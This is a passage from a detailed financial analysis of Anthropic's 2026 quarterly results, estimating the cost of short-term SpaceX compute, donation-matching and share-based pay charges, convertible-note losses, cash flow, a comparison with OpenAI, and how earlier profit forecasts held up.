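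Anthropic's compute expense was about $3.4 billion in the first quarter, before it began buying from SpaceX. In the third quarter, it was about $4.9 billion apart from the $5.0 billion of short-term compute. If Anthropic still spent at least $3.4 billion with its older suppliers under multi-year contracts, at most about $1.5 billion of SpaceX's bill was among the multi-year costs. SpaceX would then have received at least $3.5 billion of the $5.0 billion, and perhaps all of it.

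This estimate assumes that Bloomberg identified Customer B correctly and that the two companies recorded about the same amount in the same quarter. The amounts might not match if the companies spread the early discount differently. Other suppliers may also have provided some of the short-term compute. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, is unlikely to be one of them, because its reported $6.8 billion deal with Anthropic is a multi-year contract.

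Anthropic had probably started buying short-term compute before the third quarter. Excluding short-term compute, it spent $4.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, less than its total compute expense of about $5.6 billion in the second. Unless its multi-year costs fell over the summer, at least $0.7 billion of the second-quarter expense was also short-term. This is consistent with SpaceX's chips becoming available in May.

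### Pay the premium or do without

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic could no longer solve the problem by signing cheaper contracts, because the capacity would not have arrived until 2027 or later. It could either pay the short-term price or do without the compute and accept fewer customers, tighter limits or slower research. It could afford to pay. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September.

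Buying short-term compute is easiest to justify for customers who pay by usage. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent at most about 18 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue, according to an estimate Downing reported. If short-term compute cost twice as much as ordinary compute, serving a dollar's worth of demand would cost 36 cents. Anthropic would still have 64 cents left toward its other expenses, which it would forgo by turning the customer away.

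Subscribers are a less clear case, and the first SpaceX capacity was mainly for them. Someone who pays $100 a month doesn't pay more when Anthropic raises the usage limits. Anthropic benefits later, if people recommend the subscription to colleagues or keep one they would otherwise have canceled.

Research brings in no revenue until a new model is ready, but a delay of a few months could still lose Anthropic money, because customers might move their work to a rival's better model. The value of avoiding such a delay depends on how good the new model is and what rivals release in the meantime, and Anthropic could only guess at both when it signed.

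Anthropic has software that distributes its work among different chips and cloud providers, as Forlini describes, so it can serve customers on capacity it would otherwise have used for research. The extra compute was therefore worth as much as the work Anthropic would have dropped without it. A sensible company drops its least valuable work first, and for Anthropic that may well have been research experiments rather than sales. If so, the 64 cents is an optimistic estimate of what the last and most expensive chips brought in.

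Anthropic could have raised prices to reduce demand to fit the available chips. Prices had in effect already risen in the spring, whether or not Anthropic intended it, because Opus 4.7 cost the same per token as its predecessor but divided the same text into more tokens. The Decoder cites an OpenRouter analysis that found costs rose 12% to 27% for prompts of more than 2,000 tokens. Another increase in the summer would have been risky while OpenAI was cutting its own prices.

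In hindsight, Anthropic would have saved money by ordering more multi-year compute in 2025. But it could then have owed billions of dollars for chips it didn't need if it had grown fast, but not as fast as it did.

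## How much of the swing to a loss came from short-term compute?

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's operating result fell by $1,541 million, from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Revenue rose by $5,401 million, so operating expenses must have risen by $6,942 million. Compute accounted for about $4.3 billion of that increase, or 62%.

Anthropic's compute expense rose by less than its revenue in the third quarter. After paying for all its compute, both short-term and multi-year, it had about $7.1 billion left, up from about $6.0 billion in the second quarter. It made a loss because its other expenses rose by about $2.6 billion.

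### Where the extra $6.9 billion went

The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, with derived figures in italics. Small differences come from rounding.

| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Revenue | 11,555 | 16,956 | *+5,401* |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | *5,560* | 9,863 | *+4,300* |
| Stock-based compensation and donation matching | *1,220* | *3,030* | *+1,810* |
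| All other operating expenses | *3,800* | *4,630* | *+830* |
| Operating result | 974 | −567 | *−1,541* |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) lists $1.07 billion of stock-based compensation and $1.96 billion of non-cash charitable contributions for the third quarter. Anthropic rounds the second figure, its donation charge, to $2.0 billion.

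These two expenses totaled an estimated $1.2 billion in the second quarter. That is the difference between adjusted operating income, which excludes only these expenses, and the actual operating profit of $974 million. Nolan puts adjusted operating income at 19% of second-quarter revenue, or about $2.2 billion. Deutscher reports that it rose by $300 million to $2.5 billion in the third quarter, which also implies $2.2 billion for the second. Because the 19% is rounded, the estimate could be off by about $60 million.

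Some of that $1.2 billion was probably donation matching. If stock-based compensation was already $1.07 billion in the second quarter, about $150 million is left for donations, and more if compensation was lower, as it may well have been at a fast-growing company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors before its share sale included a non-cash expense for charity. If those figures covered only the first half of the year, as the first public filing did, Anthropic had recorded such a charge by June. The donation charge would then have risen by at most about $1.8 billion between the two quarters, and possibly by much less.

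The remaining expenses, which presumably include cash salaries, marketing and legal costs, rose by 22% while revenue rose by 47%. If they had grown as fast as revenue, the operating loss would have been about $950 million larger.

### The donation-matching program

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and employees can pledge some of those shares to charity. About half of employees do so, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company contributes three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each that a newer employee pledges.

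The terms differ because Anthropic made its offer less generous over time. Its job listings once promised a 3-to-1 match on up to half of an employee's shares, and later a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter. For two employees with equal share grants, Anthropic's maximum match is six times as large for the one recruited under the earlier terms.

If a longer-serving employee gives a charity 1,000 shares worth $60 each, Anthropic adds 3,000 shares and records their $180,000 value as an expense. The charity receives shares worth $240,000 in total. Anthropic pays no cash because it matches the gift with its own stock. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company uses Class N shares for the match. These have no vote, but Anthropic says in its registration statement that they otherwise carry the same rights as the Class A shares it sells to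 the public, except for rules on conversion.

Existing shareholders bear the cost because they own a slightly smaller part of the company afterward. In May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Sacra. At that valuation, $1.96 billion is about 0.2% of the company.

In explaining the loss, Anthropic gave the size of the charge but no reason for its timing. American accounting rules generally require a company to record a gift of shares when it makes the gift or when its promise to give becomes unconditional, at the shares' value on that date. An employee's pledge therefore doesn't necessarily create an expense right away. Most likely, employees completed a large batch of gifts between July and September, perhaps because they knew the stock market listing would bring restrictions on selling and giving away shares.

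The rising value of the shares must also have increased the charge. By the summer, matching the same number of shares cost Anthropic more than twice as much as it had in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion.

The charge will very probably recur, although its size may vary a great deal from quarter to quarter. Canelakes quotes a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would require Anthropic to give about $53 billion at a price of $95 a share. The third-quarter charge is less than 4% of that $53 billion. If Anthropic recorded a tenth of the $53 billion in one quarter, the expense would be more than nine times the third quarter's operating loss.

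Such a quarter probably won't come before the spring of 2027. Most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days after the share sale, until mid-May, before they can sell. The wait could end sooner once Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results. Pollard also reports that many employees can't give away most of their shares until the spring. The charge could therefore be small for a quarter or two and then jump.

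Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, to a separate charitable fund called the Public Benefit Fund. It announced the fund in October, after the third quarter had ended, so the fund doesn't account for any of the $1.96 billion. Gifts from the fund could create further non-cash expenses later.

### How much of the $5.0 billion was extra cost?

The $5.0 billion is the full amount Anthropic spent on short-term compute, and only the premium over multi-year prices was an extra cost. Deutscher calls the full amount a "$5 billion charge", but "charge" usually suggests a one-off cost, such as writing down the value of a building.

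Treating the whole $5.0 billion as extra implies that, without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $4.4 billion and supported $17.0 billion of revenue with only $4.9 billion of compute. That is implausible because compute would have been 29% of revenue, and the lowest share in any quarter so far is 48%.

If short-term compute costs a fraction *p* more than comparable multi-year compute, the same capacity would have cost 5.0 / (1 + *p*) billion dollars at multi-year prices. The extra cost is the difference:

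extra cost = 5.0 × *p* / (1 + *p*) billion dollars

With a premium of 25%, for example, *p* is 0.25. The capacity would have cost $4.0 billion under multi-year contracts, so the extra cost is $1.0 billion. (Taking 25% of $5.0 billion would give $1.25 billion, which is too much because the $5.0 billion already includes the premium.)

The table gives the result for several premiums, in billions of dollars.

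| Premium | Cost at multi-year prices | Extra cost | Operating result without the extra cost |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10% | 4.55 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| 13% | 4.42 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 4.17 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 45% | 3.45 | 1.55 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.93 |

A premium of about 13% would account for the entire operating loss, and one of about 45% would account for the entire $1,541 million swing. Anthropic calls the difference in price significant, and the few public prices are consistent with a premium of either 20% or 100%. The premium was therefore probably large enough to turn a small profit into a loss. It is much less certain that it was large enough to explain the whole swing, since a 20% premium would explain only about half.

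The 45% figure is also somewhat too low, because it leaves out any premium Anthropic paid in the second quarter, when it probably bought at least $0.7 billion of short-term compute. If so, short-term spending rose by at most $4.3 billion, and the premium would have to be about 56% for that increase to explain the whole swing. The 13% figure doesn't need this correction, because it concerns only the third quarter's loss.

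All these calculations assume that Anthropic would have bought the same amount of compute at the lower price. It might have bought more, in which case its expenses would have fallen by less than the table suggests.

### Removing one cause at a time

Without the $1.96 billion donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, even at the price it actually paid for short-term compute.

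Compute also rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, as Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) points out. If the share had stayed at 48%, Anthropic would have spent about $8.2 billion on compute instead of $9.9 billion, and would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion even with the donation charge.

Either change would have prevented the loss and left Anthropic with more profit than in the second quarter. MarketWatch's headline that the computing bill "erased" the profit is therefore only partly right. The loss was only 3% of revenue, so almost any large expense can look like the reason for it. Even the $600 million of price cuts and discounts was slightly larger than the loss.

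Dividing each amount by the size of the swing doesn't show how much of the swing each one caused. The donation charge is 127% of the $1,541 million swing and the increase in compute's share of revenue is worth 111%, for a total of 238%. The total exceeds 100% because sales growth and slower-growing expenses offset much of their effect.

We get a better comparison by asking what would have happened if every expense had grown at the same rate as revenue. The second quarter's operating profit was 8.4% of revenue, and the same margin in the third quarter would have produced $1.43 billion. The actual result was $2.0 billion worse:

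| Expense | Effect on the operating result, compared with growth in line with revenue |
| --- | ---: |
| Compute and infrastructure | −$1.7 billion |
| Stock-based compensation and donation matching | −$1.2 billion |
| All other operating expenses | +$0.95 billion |

By this measure, compute accounted for about 58% of the swing, and stock-based compensation and donation matching accounted for the other 42%. The compute figure covers all contracts, including long-term ones. The short-term premium would have to be at least 52% to explain the whole $1.7 billion. If it was lower, Anthropic also used more compute per dollar of revenue than in the spring, perhaps for research.

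These results depend on treating the second quarter as normal, but compute's share of revenue was unusually low then. The first half as a whole is a more cautious baseline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the first-half compute expense, which was 55% of revenue. At that share, Anthropic would have spent only about $550 million less on compute in the third quarter and almost exactly broken even.

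The donation counterfactual also has a weakness. Matching helps Anthropic recruit and keep people who care about charity, and without it the company might have had to pay them more.

### What if Anthropic had not bought the compute?

The calculations so far have kept revenue fixed at $16,956 million. That would be reasonable if Anthropic could have bought the same chips at a lower price, but multi-year capacity wasn't available at short notice, so its realistic alternative was to manage with about $4.9 billion of compute.

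If each dollar spent on compute had brought in $2.08 of revenue, as in the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue would have been about $10.1 billion, less than in that quarter. With other expenses unchanged, its operating loss would have been about $2.4 billion, four times the actual loss.

If Anthropic had instead cut research to protect its customers, it could have kept its full revenue and made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. Serving all of the third quarter's customers would have taken about $3.1 billion of compute at 18 cents per dollar of revenue, the estimated maximum for the first half. That would have left only about $1.8 billion of compute for research and Anthropic's own staff, roughly half as much as in the second quarter.

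Neither case is realistic. Revenue doesn't depend on research compute within a single quarter, and Anthropic couldn't have halved its research without risking its position against OpenAI and Google. But the two cases give a wide range for the short-term compute's effect on the third-quarter result, from improving it by $1.8 billion to reducing it by $5.0 billion.

The short-term compute paid for itself within the quarter only if Anthropic would have had at least $5.0 billion less revenue without it, or 29% of its sales (ignoring any savings on other expenses). That is nearly as much as its revenue grew from the second quarter. Such a shortfall is possible, since Anthropic would have had less compute than in the spring, but it could have cut research before turning away that many customers. The short-term compute therefore probably lowered the third-quarter result, even if it pays off later.

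## Was Anthropic profitable in the quarter by other measures?

Anthropic made a profit in the third quarter by its own adjusted measures, and its business took in more cash than it paid out. But its net loss was $23.3 billion, about 41 times its operating loss. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, with derived figures in italics and a dash for a missing figure.

| Measure | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
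| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Adjusted operating income | 2,235 | 2,463 |
| Operating result | 974 | −567 |
| Net result | −66,309 | −23,291 |
| Adjusted net income | – | 3,167 |
| Cash flow from operations | – | *about 2,700* |

The operating result worsened between the two quarters while the net loss shrank by 65%, so at least one of these measures is a poor indicator of how the business was doing.

### Adjusted operating income

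Caijing puts adjusted operating income at $2,463 million. Anthropic gets there by adding two expenses back to its operating loss:

−567 + 1,070 (stock-based compensation) + 1,960 (charitable contributions) = 2,463

This measure excludes what Anthropic paid or gave away in its own shares. Customers' payments covered the other costs of running the company, with about 15 cents left from each dollar of revenue. Those costs include training models and the full $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which Anthropic gives as the main reason for its loss.

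Adjusted operating income rose by $228 million while revenue rose by $5,401 million, so only about 4 cents of each extra dollar of revenue became adjusted profit. The adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, still above the 11% Bloomberg had reported in October. At 19%, adjusted operating income would have been about $800 million higher.

Nolan attributes the thinner margin largely to short-term compute. Total compute spending rose by about 10 cents per dollar of revenue from the second quarter, while the remaining expenses fell by about 5 cents. Donations and share-based pay can't have contributed, because the adjusted figure excludes them in both quarters.

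### The net loss and the convertible notes

Of the $23,291 million net loss, $21,936 million came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. EconoTimes lists these as derivative liabilities (obligations whose value depends on something else, such as a share price) and SAFEs (agreements under which investors pay now for shares they will receive later). Anthropic says most of the change came from the notes, which became more valuable as the company did.

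Suppose an investor lends the AI translation firm $100 million in return for a note that converts into 10 million shares. Each share is worth $10 on the day of the loan, so the promised shares are worth the same amount as the loan. The table, which leaves out interest, shows what happens as the share price rises.

| Date | Share price | Value of the note | Loss in the period |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
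| Loan | $10 | $100 million | – |
| Three months later | $15 | $150 million | $50 million |
| Conversion | $18 | $180 million | $30 million |
| A year after conversion | $25 | – | 0 |

Until the note converts, the firm has to record it as a debt at its current value. The debt grows by $80 million in all, and the firm records each increase as a loss. When the note converts, the investor receives ordinary shares and the debt disappears. A company doesn't record a loss when its ordinary shares rise in value.

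Conversely, if the share price had fallen from $15 to $12, the firm would have recorded a $30 million gain while its owners got poorer.

The $80 million is still a real cost to the firm's other owners. They gave up 10 million shares to raise $100 million, when about 5.6 million shares would have raised the same amount at the later price of $18. But the firm needed the money earlier, when its shares were worth less. The loss therefore results from how the firm raised money and how much its value has risen since, and is unrelated to whether its translation business is profitable.

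Anthropic's results fit this explanation. In the second quarter, the company had its first operating profit but also a net loss of $66.3 billion, the largest of any quarter in its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss*). Investors' valuation of the company more than doubled between February and May, to $965 billion.

These losses should end once the notes convert, as notes of this kind commonly do when a company goes public. Mowshowitz already described the notes in October as "de facto converted". If they converted in November, Anthropic's fourth-quarter accounts will include a final change in their value, from September 30 until the conversion. That could produce another very large net loss, because the share sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, though the third-quarter figure presumably already reflects some of the increase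 in Anthropic's value since May.

### What remains of the net loss

Without the changes in value, Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter would still have been about $1.4 billion, as 정 calculated in the Korean news report *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (2026). That is $788 million more than the operating loss, so Anthropic had other costs that the operating loss doesn't include, such as interest, tax or the expense of raising money.

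Those other costs were much larger in the first half of the year, and they have caused some confusion. Anthropic's operating loss for those six months was $693 million, but *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026), puts it at more than $8 billion. Damodaran subtracts $72 billion for the notes from a total loss of $80 billion. The result still includes about $7.7 billion of other costs below the operating line.

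Anthropic also reports adjusted net income, which was $3,167 million in the third quarter. Adding back the changes in value, stock-based compensation and charitable contributions turns the net loss into a profit of only $1,675 million. Anthropic must therefore have excluded about $1.5 billion in other costs, probably related to its financing.

Adjusted net income was $704 million higher than adjusted operating income. Interest on Anthropic's $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments very likely explains the difference. Most of that money came from investors, so adjusted net income is a weak guide to whether selling access to Claude is profitable. It will probably rise even if the business doesn't improve, because Anthropic raised another $117.6 billion in November, before fees. At 4% interest, that sum would earn about $1.2 billion a quarter before tax, twice the third quarter's operating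 loss.

### Cash flow

Cash flow from operations is the money a company receives from running its business minus the money it pays to run it. It excludes money from investors and purchases of long-lasting assets such as buildings. A company with positive cash flow from operations can pay its staff and suppliers without raising more money.

Sacra puts Anthropic's operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with −$2 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz gives $3.9 billion for the first half, so operating cash flow in the third quarter must have been about $2.7 billion, or 16% of revenue.

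Anthropic could take in cash despite an operating loss because $3.03 billion of its expenses required no payment. Adding those expenses back to the loss gives about $2.5 billion, most of the $2.7 billion. Interest could easily account for the rest, as could depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over several years after the company has paid for it.

Cash flow also depends on when payments are made. A customer who pays $12 million in September for a year of service adds $12 million to the third quarter's cash flow, but Anthropic records the revenue gradually over the following year. Paying suppliers late also raises cash flow. If Anthropic paid every compute bill a month late, it would have paid about $1.4 billion less in the quarter than it recorded as an expense, because its bills were growing so quickly. Customers who pay late reduce cash flow. If they all paid a month late,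 Anthropic would have received about $1.8 billion less than its revenue. Both estimates use each quarter's monthly average. A single quarter's cash flow can therefore differ from what the business earns by a billion dollars or more.

Operating cash flow leaves out chip purchases, so it overstates how much cash most AI companies that own data centers generate. This is less of a problem for Anthropic at the moment. Damodaran notes that its accounts show little investment in its own computing equipment, since it mostly rents. Rent counts as an operating payment, so the $2.7 billion is what was left after Anthropic paid for most of the chips it used. Operating cash flow will leave out more of its spending on chips as it builds more of its own infrastructure.

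By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion in October. It had therefore used roughly $10 billion in five years, less than half of the net loss it reported for the third quarter alone. AP's report that Anthropic "lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion" is correct but could give the impression that the money is gone.

### Is share-based pay a real cost?

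Mowshowitz concluded from the first-half figures that "Anthropic is profitable", based on the positive cash flow and the argument that the losses from the notes were only a revaluation. He wrote before Anthropic disclosed the third-quarter operating loss, but he could make the same case for the third quarter, when cash flow was again positive and the notes again accounted for nearly all of the net loss.

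Critics of adjusted figures answer that share-based pay is a cost to the owners, whose part of the company shrinks, as EconoTimes notes.

Suppose two firms each have annual revenue of $100 million, non-staff costs of $80 million and staff pay worth $15 million. One pays its staff entirely in cash, and the other pays them $10 million in cash and $5 million in shares. Both have an operating profit of $5 million, but the second reports adjusted operating income of $10 million because that measure leaves out pay in shares. If the second firm had instead sold $5 million of shares to investors and spent the money on salaries, the effect on its owners would have been the same, but those salaries would have been counted as a cost.

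From a shareholder's perspective, the critics are right to count share-based pay. Doing so reduces Anthropic's adjusted operating income from $2.5 billion to about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The company is still profitable on that basis, and shows a loss only if the donation charge is also counted. That $1.96 billion charge will probably recur, though someone who considers it a one-off could reasonably leave it out.

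Share-based pay is also likely to grow. At the end of September, Anthropic had $32.3 billion of expense still to record for restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees shares if they meet certain conditions, usually staying for a set time. Spread evenly over four years, that would be about $2.0 billion a quarter, nearly twice the third-quarter figure, before any new grants. Some private companies grant units that deliver shares only after a stock market listing, and they record much of the accumulated expense at that point. If Anthropic's units work this way, its fourth-quarter operating result could be far worse than the third quarter's even if the underlying business doesn't change.

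Even the recorded expense can understate what owners give up, because accounting rules generally fix the cost of an award at its value on the day the company grants it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), employees held about 1.03 billion restricted stock units, worth $85 billion at the $83 offer price, and options on another 1.77 billion shares. The $232.5 billion total doesn't subtract what employees have to pay to exercise their options. Defenders of the accounting rule would say that most of the increase in value since the grants is an investment gain, which employees earned by holding a risky asset, as outside investors did, and that it shouldn't be counted as a wage.

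A separate dispute concerns the cost of training. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, points out that Anthropic's 80% margin leaves out the cost of training its models. That margin means serving customers costs 20 cents per dollar of revenue, close to the estimate of at most 18 cents for the first half. It helps in deciding whether to take on another customer, but it is a poor measure of whether the company makes money, because training is a regular expense, like electricity, for a company that has to keep training new models to keep its customers.

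### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. The figures come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report relaying The Wall Street Journal's account of investor documents. OpenAI hasn't published them in a securities filing, so they are less certain than Anthropic's. The table is in billions of dollars.

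| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Growth on previous quarter | 47% | *49%* |
| Adjusted operating result | 2.5 | −10.9 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Stock-based compensation | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Adjusted result after stock-based compensation | *1.4* | *−13.5* |

Both companies grew by almost the same percentage. OpenAI's adjusted loss widened from $10.1 billion, but its revenue grew faster than the loss, so it lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50. The Journal wrote that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

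The choice of measure can reverse the apparent trend at OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* gives OpenAI's second-quarter operating loss as $12.3 billion, which apparently includes stock-based compensation. On the same basis, the loss grew to about $13.5 billion in the third quarter. The $10.9 billion figure for the third quarter is lower because it excludes stock-based compensation.

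Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. When a cloud provider sells access to Claude, Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue. OpenAI records only its own share of sales through some of its partners, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20. Anthropic's method adds $100 to revenue and $20 to expenses, while OpenAI's adds $80 to revenue. The profit is the same, but Anthropic's method makes revenue larger and the profit margin smaller.

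This difference probably doesn't explain Anthropic's lead in revenue. Cloud providers would have had to keep about $7 billion of Anthropic's revenue to account for the whole lead. But Anthropic's expenses other than compute, share-based pay and donations totaled only $4.6 billion, which presumably includes the providers' share and must also cover cash salaries and marketing.

The method also can't explain the $13.4 billion gap between the two adjusted results, because it changes revenue and expenses by the same amount. The gap comes partly from higher costs at OpenAI, which spent about $20.9 billion before share-based pay, while Anthropic spent $14.5 billion. One likely reason is that OpenAI serves far more people who don't pay. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, according to Sacra, and 金融界 puts the number of paying users at just over 100 million.

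Financing distorts OpenAI's net results as it does Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors cites annual accounts in which OpenAI lost $20.92 billion from operations on revenue of $13.07 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, and the newsletter attributes the additional loss of roughly $40 billion to the revaluation of convertible and preferred instruments. Comparing the two companies' net losses would therefore mostly show which company's valuation rose faster while it had such instruments outstanding. Operating results exclude that effect. On that measure, OpenAI lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue that year, and Anthropic lost about 3 cents in the third quarter of 2026.

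## What had been forecast about the first profitable quarter?

Anthropic did better in the second quarter of 2026 than it had told investors to expect. Its third-quarter result either beat the best-known forecast or fell far short of it, depending on which kind of profit the forecasters meant. The table compares the main forecasts and early figures with the results Anthropic later filed.

| Date | Forecast or early figure | Filed result |
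| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2025 | No full-year profit before 2028 | Operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
| May 2026 | Q2 revenue of $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion |
| May 2026 | Q2 operating profit of $559 million | $974 million, or $2,235 million adjusted |
| May 2026 | Q2 compute at 56% of revenue | 48% |
| July 2026 | Q3 profit above $1 billion | Operating loss of $567 million, or adjusted profit of $2,463 million |
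| August 2026 | Q2 revenue above $11.5 billion | $11.56 billion |
| October 2026 | Q3 revenue of $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |
| October 2026 | Q3 adjusted operating margin of 11% | 15% |

### No profit before 2028

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic told investors not to expect a full-year profit before 2028, according to The Decoder. That forecast was reasonable at the time because compute alone cost the company more than its revenue. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, puts the operating loss for the whole year at more than $8 billion.

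Revenue then grew much faster than planned. According to Analytics Drift, a technology news site, Amodei told a developer conference in May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year but saw 80-fold growth in the first quarter (presumably an annual rate). Tenfold annual growth would have raised revenue from $2.04 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to about $6.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but actual revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion.

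Anthropic will very probably be profitable in 2026 by its adjusted measure, two years ahead of that guidance. Its adjusted operating income totaled $4.7 billion in the second and third quarters. The first quarter's adjusted loss can't have been larger than its operating loss of $1.67 billion, because the adjustments only add expenses back. Adjusted operating income for the first nine months was therefore at least $3.0 billion. If share-based pay and donations are counted as expenses, Anthropic needs an operating profit of more than $1.26 billion in the fourth quarter to break even for the year.

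### The projection of May 2026

While raising money in May, Anthropic told investors that it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, $559 million. It expected compute spending to fall from 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter to 56 cents in the second.

Anthropic's revenue to date supported the revenue projection, even though half the quarter remained. Quartz cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's 2026 revenue had reached $10 billion by about May 20. Subtracting first-quarter revenue leaves about $5.3 billion for the first 50 days of the second quarter. At the same daily rate, the full quarter would have brought in about $9.6 billion, so Anthropic needed only modest further growth to reach its projection, which it beat by 6%.

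It is harder to say how far Anthropic beat its profit projection. Two secondary sources, Analytics Drift and the educational site Aesop Academy, say that the $559 million included the cost of training models but excluded stock-based compensation. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, said only that Anthropic's accounting methods were unclear. Anthropic probably did exclude stock-based compensation, since it also gave investors adjusted figures in August and October, but this isn't confirmed.

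If Anthropic did leave out stock-based compensation, the closest match among its results is adjusted operating income. Eastmoney's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元同比增长1127% 调整后营业利润24.63亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing, gives this as $2,235 million, four times the projection. Of the extra $1.7 billion, about $0.7 billion came from higher revenue, $0.5 billion from lower compute expense and $0.5 billion from lower other expenses.

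The adjusted result isn't perfectly comparable to the May projection, because it also leaves out donations, which the projection may have included. If the projection covered every operating expense, it should be compared with the operating profit of $974 million, which was $415 million higher. The projection was too low on any of these definitions. A company raising money has a reason to sound optimistic, but one that plans to go public soon also has a reason to set targets it can beat.

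### Did SpaceX's reduced fee create the profit?

Critics said at the time that the projected profit was misleading, because Anthropic was getting some of its compute at a discount. SpaceX confirms the discount in its prospectus, which describes "capacity ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee". May and June were two of the three months in what Anthropic expected to be its first profitable quarter.

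Ed Zitron, a writer strongly critical of the AI industry, made the case most fully in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (2026). He argued that Anthropic's costs normally rise in line with its revenue and that the second quarter looked different only because SpaceX charged less. He called the profit "a result of accountancy" and predicted that it would disappear once Anthropic paid the full fee. Analytics Drift's newsletter *Today's signal* also warned readers about the discount.

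SpaceX hasn't published the reduced fee, but its accounts give a rough upper limit on what Anthropic paid. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter, up from $737 million a year earlier, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). Fortune (2026) attributes most of the increase to cloud agreements with Google and Anthropic, and the rest to Grok subscriptions and advertising on X. Even if the whole increase came from Anthropic, Anthropic would have paid only about $1.8 billion. Two months at the full rate of $1.25 billion a month would have cost $2.5 billion, so the reduction was at least about $0.7 billion.

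Judging by its own accounts, Anthropic probably bought at least $0.7 billion of short-term compute in the second quarter. If all of that came from SpaceX, the reduction was at most $1.8 billion.

The table shows what Anthropic's second-quarter results would have been at the full fee, with revenue unchanged. The last row covers the extreme case in which SpaceX charged nothing for the two months. All amounts are derived and are in billions of dollars.

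| Reduction in the fee | Operating result at full fee | Adjusted operating income at full fee | Compute as a share of revenue |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 54% |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 64% |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 70% |

Zitron was right about the May projection, because even the smallest likely reduction, $0.7 billion, was larger than the $559 million profit Anthropic expected. The actual operating profit of $974 million was larger than a $0.7 billion reduction but smaller than a $1.8 billion one. Adjusted operating income, which is probably the measure Anthropic used in May, was larger than both.

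But Zitron also claimed that "nothing has changed" in Anthropic's economics, which is inconsistent with the accounts. Compute had already halved as a share of revenue, to 72%, in the first quarter of 2026, before Anthropic had bought anything from SpaceX. Even in the extreme case, it would have fallen slightly further in the second quarter, to 70%. It was only 58% in the third quarter, which is a better test because the May and June discount had ended and Anthropic was buying a lot of expensive short-term compute.

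Costs also didn't rise in line with revenue. Between the first and third quarters, revenue grew 3.6-fold and compute expense 2.9-fold.

Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the fee was lower while SpaceX was still bringing capacity online, and paying proportionally less for fewer chips isn't a discount. Anthropic's original agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs, of which about 220,000 were at Colossus 1 and already running. If Anthropic had only those in May and June, a fee proportional to the number of chips would have been about $1.7 billion for the two months. This is below the $1.8 billion limit, so the missing chips could account for the whole reduction.

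Zitron doubted there was much of a ramp-up, because Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits as soon as it announced the deal. But Anthropic could have raised them with Colossus 1 alone. The dispute depends on how many chips Anthropic could use in each of the two months, which neither company has disclosed.

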